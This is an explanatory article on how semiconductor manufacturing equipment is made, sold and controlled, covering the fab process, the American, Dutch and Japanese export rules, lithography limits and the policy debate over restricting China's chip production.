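# Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment and their coordination among allies

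## How chips are made and how exports are controlled

Export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment bar companies from selling certain machines that turn silicon wafers into computer chips abroad without a government's permission. Most of the world's leading makers of these machines are based in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan, and all three countries restrict sales to China. The American government first pressed for such limits in 2018, over a single Dutch machine, and issued its own broad set in October 2022. It says it aims to hold back China's production of advanced chips used in weapons and artificial intelligence. Japan and the Netherlands introduced narrower rules in 2023. The three countries' rules still differ, and in December 2026 Congress was considering a bill that would push the allies to align their rules more closely with the American ones.

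The industry calls a chip factory a fab, and a company that builds machines for fabs a toolmaker. The effect that an export control on one kind of machine can have depends on where the machine is used in chip production.

### One wafer's way through the fab

A wafer is a disc of almost pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A supplier saws it from a long ingot and polishes it, and the fab then builds chips on its surface in layers. The process involves dozens of layers and thousands of separate steps, according to Li (2023), *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a primer from the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

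Work on a layer starts with deposition, in which a machine covers the wafer with a very thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Some machines let gases react on the wafer's surface (chemical vapour deposition), while others knock atoms off a solid block so that they settle on the wafer (physical vapour deposition). The newest chips also need atomic layer deposition, which builds up the film one layer of atoms at a time. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, are the largest suppliers of deposition machines overall. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, is strong in atomic layer deposition.

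The wafer next goes to a track, a machine that spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over the film. Two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, build nearly all the tracks used in advanced chipmaking.

The next step is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern. Light projects the pattern of a master plate, called the reticle, onto the resist, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image on the way. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Simple chips need only light of 365 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Immersion DUV, or deep ultraviolet lithography with water between lens and wafer, uses 193 nanometres, and ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell machines for it. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, uses 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells those machines. Canon, also Japanese, competes in the older kinds of lithography. Light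 makes the usual type of resist soluble, and the track then washes away the exposed parts, leaving a stencil.

An etching machine cuts the film through the openings in the stencil. Dry etching uses reactive gases and can make very fine features, while wet etching uses chemical baths and suits coarser work. The leading suppliers of dry-etching machines differ by material. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from about 2021, Applied Materials and Lam Research together accounted for 84 per cent of the machines that etch conducting films, and Tokyo Electron for 60 per cent of those that etch insulating films.

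Some layers also need ion implantation, in which a machine shoots electrically charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. This turns a patch of silicon into part of a transistor, the switch that chips are built from. Another machine then repairs the crystal with a short burst of intense heat. The main makers of ion implanters are two American companies, Applied Materials and Axcelis.

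Cleaning machines strip off leftover resist and debris, and polishing machines flatten the surface so that the next layer has an even base. Screen, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research dominate wet cleaning. Applied Materials leads in polishing, ahead of Hwatsing, a Chinese challenger. Throughout the process, measuring and inspection machines check that each film has the right thickness, that each pattern lines up with the one beneath and that no stray particle has ruined a circuit. KLA, an American company, specialises in these machines. Without them, a fab would discover a fault only weeks later, after repeating it on many more wafers.

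The wafer then returns to deposition and the cycle repeats, hundreds of times according to Li. A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, from a few dozen to several thousand, and other machines test them and mount them in protective packages.

CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, has calculated each country's share of the world market from toolmakers' reported revenue. Its figures for 2024 and Lin's older ones show how unevenly the trade is spread across countries.

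| Step | Main makers | Share by makers' country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | CSET, 2024 |
| Resist coating, advanced | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% | Lin, about 2021 |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | CSET, 2024 |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | CSET, 2024 |
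| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Japan 72%, US 16% | Lin, about 2021 |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | US 60% | CSET, 2024 |

Market share is a crude measure of technical ability, as CSET itself warns. Chinese companies sold 7 per cent of all deposition machines in 2024 but less than 1 per cent of atomic layer deposition machines, the most demanding kind. A company's nationality can also be unclear. Lin counts the sales of Mattson Technology as American, while CSET counts them as Chinese. Mattson makes heating and resist-stripping machines in the United States, but Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state-backed investor, bought it in 2016.

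### Nodes and kinds of chip

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or node, after a length in nanometres. This length once matched a real dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. On a "3-nanometre" chip, even the most tightly packed wires repeat at intervals of more than 20 nanometres. A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same work, but two companies can give different numbers to chips of similar density. A law that relies on node names therefore also needs a physical test.

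American rules count logic chips, the processors that calculate, as advanced if they are made at 16/14 nanometres or below. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party, explained this threshold in its 2025 report on toolmakers. At about this node, the industry replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, in which current flows through a raised fin. China had little capacity at that level, and AI processors need it. The Committee calls logic chips above the threshold and up to 40 nanometres "foundational" and older ones "legacy". Cars, appliances and many weapons use these older chips, and most of the world's logic capacity is still above the threshold.

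Memory chips store data, and the rules measure them differently. DRAM is a computer's working memory, fast but blank once the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power and is what phones and solid-state drives use for storage. Makers of NAND gain capacity by stacking memory cells in layers, so the American threshold is a count: 128 layers or more. For DRAM the first American rule, in 2022, used a dimension of 18 nanometres. The present one has three tests, and a chip that meets any of them is advanced:

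- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres;
- more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre;
- more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon.

The last of these catches high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI processors and feed them data.

The thresholds cover only the most advanced logic production, but the Committee judges that they cover most of China's memory production. This is because a logic fab can earn money for decades on an old node, while memory makers upgrade all the time. China's leading companies are SMIC in logic, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND. SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, as the much larger TSMC does in Taiwan. SMIC's best-known customer is Huawei, which designs phones, network equipment and AI chips.

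### The five toolmakers and the companies behind them

Five toolmakers are much larger than the rest. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, the same order as in 2024. ASML, a Dutch company, mainly makes lithography machines. Applied Materials has the broadest product range and sells in most segments except lithography and tracks. Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells equipment for those three steps as well as tracks. KLA focuses on measurement and inspection.

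The House Select Committee estimates that the five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the market. It divided their combined 2024 revenue, $97.5 billion, by worldwide equipment sales of $117.1 billion, a figure from the industry association SEMI. The estimate is approximate because the companies' revenue includes servicing, which SEMI's total excludes, and their financial years do not coincide. Their true share of machine sales is probably somewhat lower, but the market would still be highly concentrated after any plausible correction.

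Companies that make chipmaking equipment depend on their own suppliers. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025 and bought from 5,100 suppliers. One of them, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts. ASML told investors in its 2024 annual report that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Other toolmakers also often buy half or more of their components from outside suppliers. A country that wants to make its own chipmaking machines must therefore learn to make the parts as well. China's toolmakers, the best known of which are NAURA, AMEC, Piotech and the lithography company SMEE, face that task as they grow.

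### What an export control is

An export control usually requires the seller to apply for a licence, which is official permission for a particular transaction or series of transactions. It seldom bans a product outright. Each government runs its own system. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. Exports include software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, and American law also covers goods that a buyer abroad sends on to another country.

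Suppose that an American toolmaker receives an order for an etching machine from a fab in China. Its lawyers have three things to check.

Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the machine. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a control list that describes goods by their technical properties and gives each entry a code. The most important codes for chipmaking machines are 3B001 and 3B002. If an etching machine fits an entry that BIS controls for China, the toolmaker needs a licence to export it there, whoever the customer is. This is called a country-wide control. By the Select Committee's count, American country-wide controls cover more than three dozen types of machine, all of them useful only for advanced chips.

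If the etcher fits no such entry, the lawyers check the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a danger to American security or foreign policy. Under this end-user control, exports to a listed organisation need a licence even when other buyers in China would not need one for the same machine. Two other American lists are easy to confuse with the Entity List. The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies limits investment in their securities, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not itself ban exports. The Committee calls companies on any of the three lists, and their known affiliates, "restricted entities", so a sale to a restricted entity in its statistics may not have needed a licence, let alone broken the law.

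Finally, end-use controls restrict exports according to their purpose. They apply to any activity the government wants to hinder, whoever carries it out. American rules require a licence for exports to any fab in China that makes chips beyond the advanced thresholds. When the Committee reported in 2025, BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List, but the company still fell under the end-use rule because it produced advanced DRAM.

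Officials judge each application by a licensing policy set in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they decide each one on its facts. In October 2022 BIS chose a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs and case-by-case review for foreign-owned ones in China. The licensing policy can matter more than whether a company is on the Entity List. BIS added SMIC to the list in 2020, but with a lenient policy for much of what it bought, and later licensed machines for it.

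A country-wide control is the easiest to enforce, because the seller needs to know only what the machine is and where it is going, but it also cuts off harmless customers. This is a serious problem for the many machines that fabs use to make both advanced and older chips, which the Committee calls "node-agnostic", and governments have mostly left these to end-user and end-use controls. Those controls let makers of ordinary chips keep buying, but they require the seller to know who is really behind an order and what the fab will use the machine for after delivery. Lists of restricted companies are also always somewhat out of date. SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers that the Committee links to Huawei, were each among the thirty largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but the United States did not restrict them until December 2024.

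### The main steps since 2018

- 2018: The Dutch government licenses ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and American officials press it to stop the sale.
- June 2019: The licence runs out with the machine still undelivered, and the Dutch government does not renew it.
- December 2020: BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List.
- October 2022: BIS restricts machines, parts and American staff for advanced fabs in China.
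- December 2022: BIS adds YMTC to the Entity List.
- January 2023: The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach an unpublished understanding on chipmaking machines.
- July 2023: Japan begins to require licences for 23 types of machine.
- September 2023: The Netherlands does the same for its more advanced immersion DUV machines, among others.
- October 2023: BIS tightens its rules and claims authority over some older Dutch immersion machines.
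- September 2024: The Dutch government takes over the licensing of those older machines.
- December 2024: BIS extends its controls to many machines made abroad but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.
- April 2025: Dutch controls widen to more measuring and inspection machines.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more (the Affiliates Rule).
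- November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.
- April 2026: Members of both parties introduce a bill to align allied controls with American ones, the subject of FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026); it becomes known as the MATCH Act.
- July 2026: Beijing objects to a move to put the bill into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports.
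- November 2026: The Dutch trade minister tells parliament that the Netherlands opposes the bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).
- December 2026: The House's defence bill appears with a softened MATCH Act in it, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report.

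## Why chipmaking machines are singled out

The United States moved to keep chipmaking machines from China four years before it restricted the sale of AI chips there. Khan (2021), in the CSET policy brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, made the fullest early case for prioritizing controls on machines. Khan argued that China could not equip an advanced fab without American, Dutch and Japanese machines. If the three countries withheld them, Chinese companies would have to keep buying advanced chips from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Those suppliers could then refuse sales to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while still selling to everyone else.

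The plan was to keep China dependent on imported chips while still letting it buy them. Since October 2022 the United States has gone further by restricting AI chips as well, and the machine controls now also protect the chip controls. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that Washington can regulate the sale of AI chips to China only while China cannot make such chips itself. McGuire, who previously worked on export controls at the White House, wants much stricter controls.

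### What makes a machine a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a product that a buyer needs, cannot make and can obtain from only a few suppliers. Khan argued that countries should restrict such a product only if every country that produces it does the same and China cannot already make it. Otherwise, the buyer goes elsewhere and the restricting country loses the sale. Khan also wanted a presumption of denial, because officials who judged applications case by case usually approved them. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, similarly concluded that the most effective controls frustrate a rival's efforts to build its own industry, and that the United States can seldom impose them alone. The MATCH Act would write chokepoint tests into American law.

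Chipmaking machines meet these conditions better than most goods. McGuire puts the five largest toolmakers' share of advanced lithography, etching and deposition machines at 100 per cent. That is slightly overstated, since ASM International is strong in atomic layer deposition, but it is Dutch, like ASML, so including it adds no new country to the list of suppliers. A fab also cannot economise on machines, which account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion that a new fab costs, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

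Chipmaking machines take a long time to copy. According to IAPS, ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to turn EUV into a commercial product. In late 2024, ASML's chief executive said China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. McGuire judges that a fab with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004. Chinese toolmakers are improving, so such estimates go out of date quickly. Even companies that buy foreign machines depend on the maker's engineers to install and maintain them.

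The machines' size makes the controls easier to enforce. Shipping one EUV machine takes three Boeing 747s. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) points out that no EUV machine has gone to China since 2019. Chips are far easier to hide. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026) describes how smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia server racks through South-East Asia, in one case using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels and stick them back on.

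A smuggled machine also matters more than a smuggled chip because it can keep producing chips. The newest immersion machines can process more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. *Multi-Patterning Issues At 7nm, 5nm*, a trade-press article in Semiconductor Engineering from before EUV entered production, estimates that a wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs about 34 lithography steps without EUV. One machine doing all 34 steps for 300 days a year could therefore handle about 53,000 finished wafers. If each wafer held 60 large AI chips and one in three worked, that would be roughly a million working chips a year. The operating days, chips per wafer and share of working chips are assumptions, and the fab would also need all its other machines. Even if the total were five times too high, one machine would still help make far more chips in a year than a suitcase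 could hold.

Later evidence has weakened the argument that these machines are unlikely to be diverted. In 2021 Khan thought there was little risk that a Chinese buyer would move a machine from an ordinary fab to an advanced one, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and had never been diverted in China before. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress that Chinese buyers of permitted immersion machines either stockpile them or divert them to more advanced production lines. IAPS describes how Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to obtain older ASML machines. Nobody had to smuggle these machines past customs, and the size that makes a machine hard to smuggle does little to stop a front company from buying it. This is one reason why the ban on EUV, which covers every buyer in China, has held better than the controls on older lithography.

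### Machines, materials, software and finished chips

Governments could restrict chip production at several other points. Khan compared the main ones, and later events have shown some of their weaknesses.

| Point of control | Main suppliers | Effect of cutting off supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | United States, Netherlands, Japan | China cannot add advanced capacity; existing fabs keep running | Purchases through affiliates; machines that serve old and new chips alike |
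| Photoresists and photomasks | Japan, United States, South Korea; also Taiwan for masks | Existing fabs lose capacity as stocks run out | A continuous trade to police, with several countries involved |
| Design software | United States | Chinese companies struggle to design advanced chips | Piracy |
| Finished chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Buyers lose computing power directly | Smuggling, remote access and large losses of revenue |

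American companies had 96 per cent of the market for chip design software when Khan wrote, and only they sold programs that could fully design an advanced chip. Khan still treated a software ban on Chinese chip designers as a fallback in case machine controls failed, because people can copy software at no cost and Chinese companies could pirate any program they had already installed on their own computers.

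A narrower restriction on chip design software would target the fabs. Every fab gives software companies a process design kit, a digital description of what its production line can make, so that customers can design chips for that line. If American companies stopped accepting kits from advanced Chinese fabs, designers could no longer use American programs to prepare chips for those fabs. Washington might need a different law to require this, because export controls cover knowledge leaving the United States, and the kits come in from China.

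Controls on materials would take effect sooner than controls on machines. Khan likened photoresist to a printer's ink cartridges. A fab that cannot buy new machines continues to run its old ones, but a fab without resist has to stop. Each resist suits a particular kind of lithography, and each photomask (another name for the reticle) belongs to one chip design, so regulators could easily tell the advanced ones from the rest. Khan nevertheless proposed these controls in addition to controls on machines. A fab buys a lithography machine once but buys resist repeatedly, so officials would have to monitor every shipment for as long as the policy lasted.

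Controls on finished chips act fastest, but they put far more trade at risk than controls on chipmaking equipment. China imported $385 billion worth of semiconductors in 2024, according to McGuire, more than it spent on any other good, including oil. The five largest toolmakers sold at least $37 billion worth of equipment there that year, roughly a tenth as much. Khan expected toolmakers to recover most of their losses in the long run, because global demand for chips would not fall and chipmakers would build fabs in other countries instead, using the same machines. Chip companies would have no similar way to replace lost Chinese customers.

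Chip controls also depend on knowledge that governments do not have and on abilities that the controls themselves do not provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these abilities: checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting its passage through a third country, and stopping a barred buyer from renting the same computing power over the internet.

Machine controls have a similar gap, however, because a Chinese company that cannot have its chips made at home can send its designs to a foreign foundry and import the chips. Controls on machines therefore limit China's access to advanced chips only if the countries with advanced fabs are also willing to turn away some customers, which was the last step of Khan's plan.

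### How finely light can print

Lithography is the hardest step to replace, because it determines how small everything else on the chip can be. The limit follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next in a dense pattern of parallel lines, or roughly the width of a single line. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else that sharpens the image. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains that engineers can lower k1 by lighting the reticle at an angle, shaping the beam with thousands of tiny mirrors and using computer simulations to correct the pattern in advance. No method can bring k1 below 0.25 in a single exposure.

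With realistic values for k1, the two leading kinds of lithography compare as follows:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = about 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = about 13 nm

The immersion result is close to the 38 nanometres that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives as the resolution of one current machine. Immersion has little room left to improve. Even at the physical limit of k1, the resolution would be about 36 nanometres. The water between lens and wafer already raises the numerical aperture above 1, which is impossible in air, and 1.35 is the highest value in the industry, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. EUV has more room to improve, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* describes a newer model with an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nanometres.

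Advanced chips need much finer patterns than immersion machines can print in one go. *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes* (Raley, Mack and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an industry forecast of the spacings in the 7-nanometre generation. In that forecast, the fins of the transistors repeat every 29 to 30 nanometres, the finest wires every 40, and the gates, which switch the current on and off, every 56 to 57. The half-pitches, or half of each spacing, are about 15, 20 and 28 nanometres, all well below the roughly 40 nanometres that immersion machines can print in a single exposure.

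The direct solution is to use light of a shorter wavelength, but this requires an entirely different machine. Glass and air both absorb light of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin and turns each one into a glowing plasma. McGuire compares the smoothness of the mirrors to that of a surface the size of the Earth with every bump under two centimetres high.

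Immersion machines are also hard to build, though less so than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the optics of the most capable immersion machines stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne, and their makers have to place every component to within a nanometre.

### Printing one layer in several passes

Fabs without EUV can get below the 40-nanometre limit by multiple patterning, which builds one fine pattern out of several coarser ones. Raley and colleagues, who worked for Tokyo Electron and the measurement company Fractilia, followed the most common method through each stage. It is called self-aligned double patterning:

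1. An immersion machine prints lines that repeat every 80 nanometres, the closest spacing it can manage.
2. An etching machine cuts the lines into a temporary layer, which leaves a row of ridges.
3. A deposition machine covers the ridges with an even film, one atomic layer at a time.
4. An etching machine strips the film from all horizontal surfaces, so that it remains only on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges themselves.
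5. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was. They repeat every 40 nanometres and act as the stencil for the layer below.

A fab that runs the procedure twice can reduce the spacing between lines to a quarter. The team's second test reduced it from 120 nanometres to 30. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines in the right places to form a circuit. Raley and colleagues count three immersion exposures for a layer of fine wiring, one for the lines and two for the cuts, compared with one EUV exposure.

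Other methods divide the pattern among several reticles and print them one after another. The machine must line up each exposure with the earlier ones, and an error of one nanometre can change how the finished circuit behaves, according to Semiconductor Engineering. By its account, the industry needed double patterning at 16/14 nanometres and quadruple patterning at 7. Engineers dreaded the eight-fold patterning that 5 nanometres might require without EUV.

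One advantage of multiple patterning is that its lines have a very even width. The film is equally thick everywhere, so the two edges of the wall that forms each line follow the same bends. Lines printed directly by an EUV machine tend to be rougher. The drawbacks of multiple patterning are mainly that it takes longer and produces more faulty chips. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) compared several ways of making very fine patterns and found that immersion and EUV cost about the same per wafer if nothing went wrong. EUV was the better option because fabs lost fewer chips and finished sooner.

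The figures below do not come from any fab, but they show why the losses mount. Suppose that each pass, meaning an exposure and the etching and deposition that go with it, leaves 98 per cent of the chips intact, and that faults occur independently.

| Passes per layer | Chips still good after one layer | Chips still good after ten such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 67% |
| 4 | 92% | 45% |
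| 8 | 85% | 20% |

Making four passes on a single layer ruins only a few chips in a hundred, but if a chip has ten such layers, more than half of the output is scrap. Each extra pass also takes machine time, so a fab with a fixed number of immersion machines finishes fewer wafers.

Without EUV, a country can still make 7-nanometre chips, as SMIC does, but it gets fewer of them and each one costs more. How much this matters depends on where governments set the threshold for controls. In 2021, when 5 nanometres was the most advanced generation in production, Khan estimated the effects of four possible thresholds.

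| China cannot make chips at or below | Lithography used below the line | Cost of the best chips it could still make, compared with 5 nm | Chinese machine purchases affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion DUV | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion DUV or EUV | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Immersion DUV or EUV | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV | Less than twice | None |

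The last row shows why there was still a case for wider controls after the ban on EUV machines. The ban cost toolmakers no existing sales, but by Khan's estimate it left China able to make chips that cost less than twice as much as the best then in production. Khan thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometres would do more, and American rules set the threshold at 16/14.

However, an immersion machine can print both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. A government that bars these machines from all of China is in effect choosing one of the top two rows of the table, while one that allows them for older chips has to trust the buyer to make only those. Much of the dispute between the American and Dutch governments is over this choice.

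Khan also considered whether lithography controls alone would be enough. Such controls would be simple, need only Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and make other machines less useful, since a fab that cannot print a pattern has little reason to buy the tools to etch it. But China could then put all its subsidies into lithography and import the other machines. Replacing every kind of advanced machine at once would be much harder. Multiple patterning strengthens the case for broader controls, because each extra pass requires more etching and deposition, where American and Japanese companies lead.

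### The military and AI reasons

CSET lists the uses of advanced chips that worry the US government: artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, surveillance tools and the latest nuclear weapons. Some of these systems contain the chips. For others, engineers use computers with advanced chips to simulate a warhead or a missile in flight during development. AI has both military and commercial uses, and its developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train models and run them for many users.

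For years the United States aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. In a September 2022 speech quoted by Pottinger in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The Trump administration adopted the same reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Ball helped draft, called for new measures to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines.

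Most chips serve civilian purposes, and the same machine can print processors for missiles or phones. Khan argued that controlling the machines would do Chinese civilians little harm because they could still import chips. That argument is weaker now that the United States also restricts AI chips. A Chinese company with no military ties may be barred from importing the chips it wants and unable to find a Chinese fab that can make them well.

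Machine controls do more to limit large-scale computing, including AI, than to keep chips out of individual weapons. Chips of 28 nanometres and older still run America's most advanced weapons systems, as Pottinger notes, but the American thresholds do not cover them. CSET maintains that older chips are no effective substitute for advanced ones. Both can be right, since a missile's guidance system does not need what an AI data centre needs. Armed forces also buy few chips and can tolerate high prices and poor yields. Khan recognised this and wanted to keep controls on electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns too slowly for mass production but could supply a small military order.

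Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, draws the opposite lesson and would also restrict machines for 28-nanometre chips, to prevent dependence on China. Pottinger compares the danger to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, because a China that dominated the supply of ordinary chips could cut off other countries. Ball cites Beijing's restrictions on rare earths as evidence that it would use such power, but leaves the decision to Congress. Khan had warned against using export controls for purely economic ends. Protection against a cut-off is not purely economic, but it justifies a much wider ban than the military argument does, including on machines whose customers mostly make parts for cars and appliances.

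### Counting chips under an AI agreement

Some researchers also value the concentrated supply of chipmaking machines because it could help governments check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an agreement under which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. A handful of fabs make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that companies have already sold.

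Other proposals build on the same fact. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting EUV machines, monitoring for new fabs and inspecting existing ones, for instance to check that they stay within a cap on chip production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines export controls and production quotas with limits built into the chips and a registry that records where they go.

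The argument has two weak points. First, developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a third to a sixtieth of the previous year's computation. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can also run on a few. Inspectors may therefore learn less from counting chips as time passes. Second, an agreement of this kind needs China's consent, which export controls do not. If the controls lead China to build a separate supply chain, production will be less concentrated, and inspectors will have more factories to find in a country with less reason to let them in.

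### The push towards self-reliance

The most serious dispute about the policy is whether denial shortens that period. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American machines, because Chinese buyers no longer trust American companies to deliver. In testimony to Congress, Charles Wessner also warned that controls may speed up the development of alternatives, and said Chinese companies had made substantial progress in machines and materials. In 2022 CSET, which had argued for the controls, saw a related danger among allies. When Washington claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology, it gives foreign companies a reason to design that technology out.

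Defenders of the controls reply that they cannot have caused China's ambition to replace foreign suppliers, because China had it long before they were imposed. Pottinger cites 2014 guidelines in which China's State Council aimed to meet 70 per cent of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025 and to lead the world in every part of the industry, including equipment, by 2030.

Export controls may have changed where Chinese subsidies go. Of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies that Khan examined, 65 per cent went to fabs, 17 per cent to chip designers and only 8 per cent to makers of machines and materials. As long as Chinese fabs could buy the best foreign machines, they had little reason to wait for worse domestic ones. An embargo gives Chinese toolmakers customers they could not otherwise have won, and those customers' engineers help them improve.

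Few supporters expect the advantage to be permanent. Pottinger concedes that export controls tend to delay a rival and seldom stop it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea of chips as a lasting chokepoint. Its evidence concerns finished chips more than machines, and better algorithms do not help a fab print finer lines. The years gained by a machine ban are worth most to people who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive. In a contest of several decades, there is more reason to fear the Chinese toolmakers that the ban helps to create.

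## How American rules reach machines made abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, cover everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They cover a machine built in the Netherlands or Japan only if it contains enough controlled American parts or has a particular kind of link to American technology. Even then, a sale may not require an American licence, and since December 2024 it often has not. The regulations now cover nearly every advanced chipmaking machine that foreign companies send to China, but Dutch and Japanese companies can ship them from home without a licence from BIS.

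### The control list and its measurements

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the main rule in the December 2024 package, set the present arrangement of the control list. It sorts chipmaking machines by how closely the bureau associates them with advanced chips. The bureau judges that most of the machines in entry 3B001 are needed only for advanced production. These require a licence for any buyer in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

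Entry 3B993, which BIS created in that package, covers machines that advanced fabs need but older fabs also use. Exporters need a licence for these only if the buyer is one of a few named companies. BIS moved seven types of machine from 3B001 to 3B993, including older immersion machines and certain etching, cleaning and annealing equipment, which replaced a country-wide control on them with one on particular buyers. Entry 3B994 applies the same buyer-based rule to some ion implanters and measuring machines, while 3B991 and 3B992 cover more ordinary equipment.

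The entries describe machines by what they can do. Entry 3B001, for example, covers the kind of etcher that cuts holes for the vertical connections in stacked memory if it removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keeps variation in etch depth to 2 per cent or less and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

For the lithography machines in 3B993, BIS looks at two figures. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. BIS calculates it with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25, the physical limit:

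- Immersion: 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = about 36 nm
- The same light in air, with the highest conceivable aperture of 1: 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1 = about 48 nm

The threshold therefore falls between immersion machines and the simpler "dry" ones. The other figure is overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. Multiple patterning depends on this accuracy. Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres belong in 3B993, while more accurate ones stay in 3B001. BIS also controls upgrade kits that raise the hourly output of either group by more than 1 per cent.

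### What the fab makes and who is buying

The end-use rule covers any item under American jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, that a seller knows is going to a fab in China where advanced chips are made. The rule treats each building as a separate fab, so a chipmaker can equip an older plant while BIS restricts the advanced one next door. If a bridge or tunnel connects the two, the seller must treat them as one fab unless BIS has issued an opinion that the older plant's technology is below the threshold.

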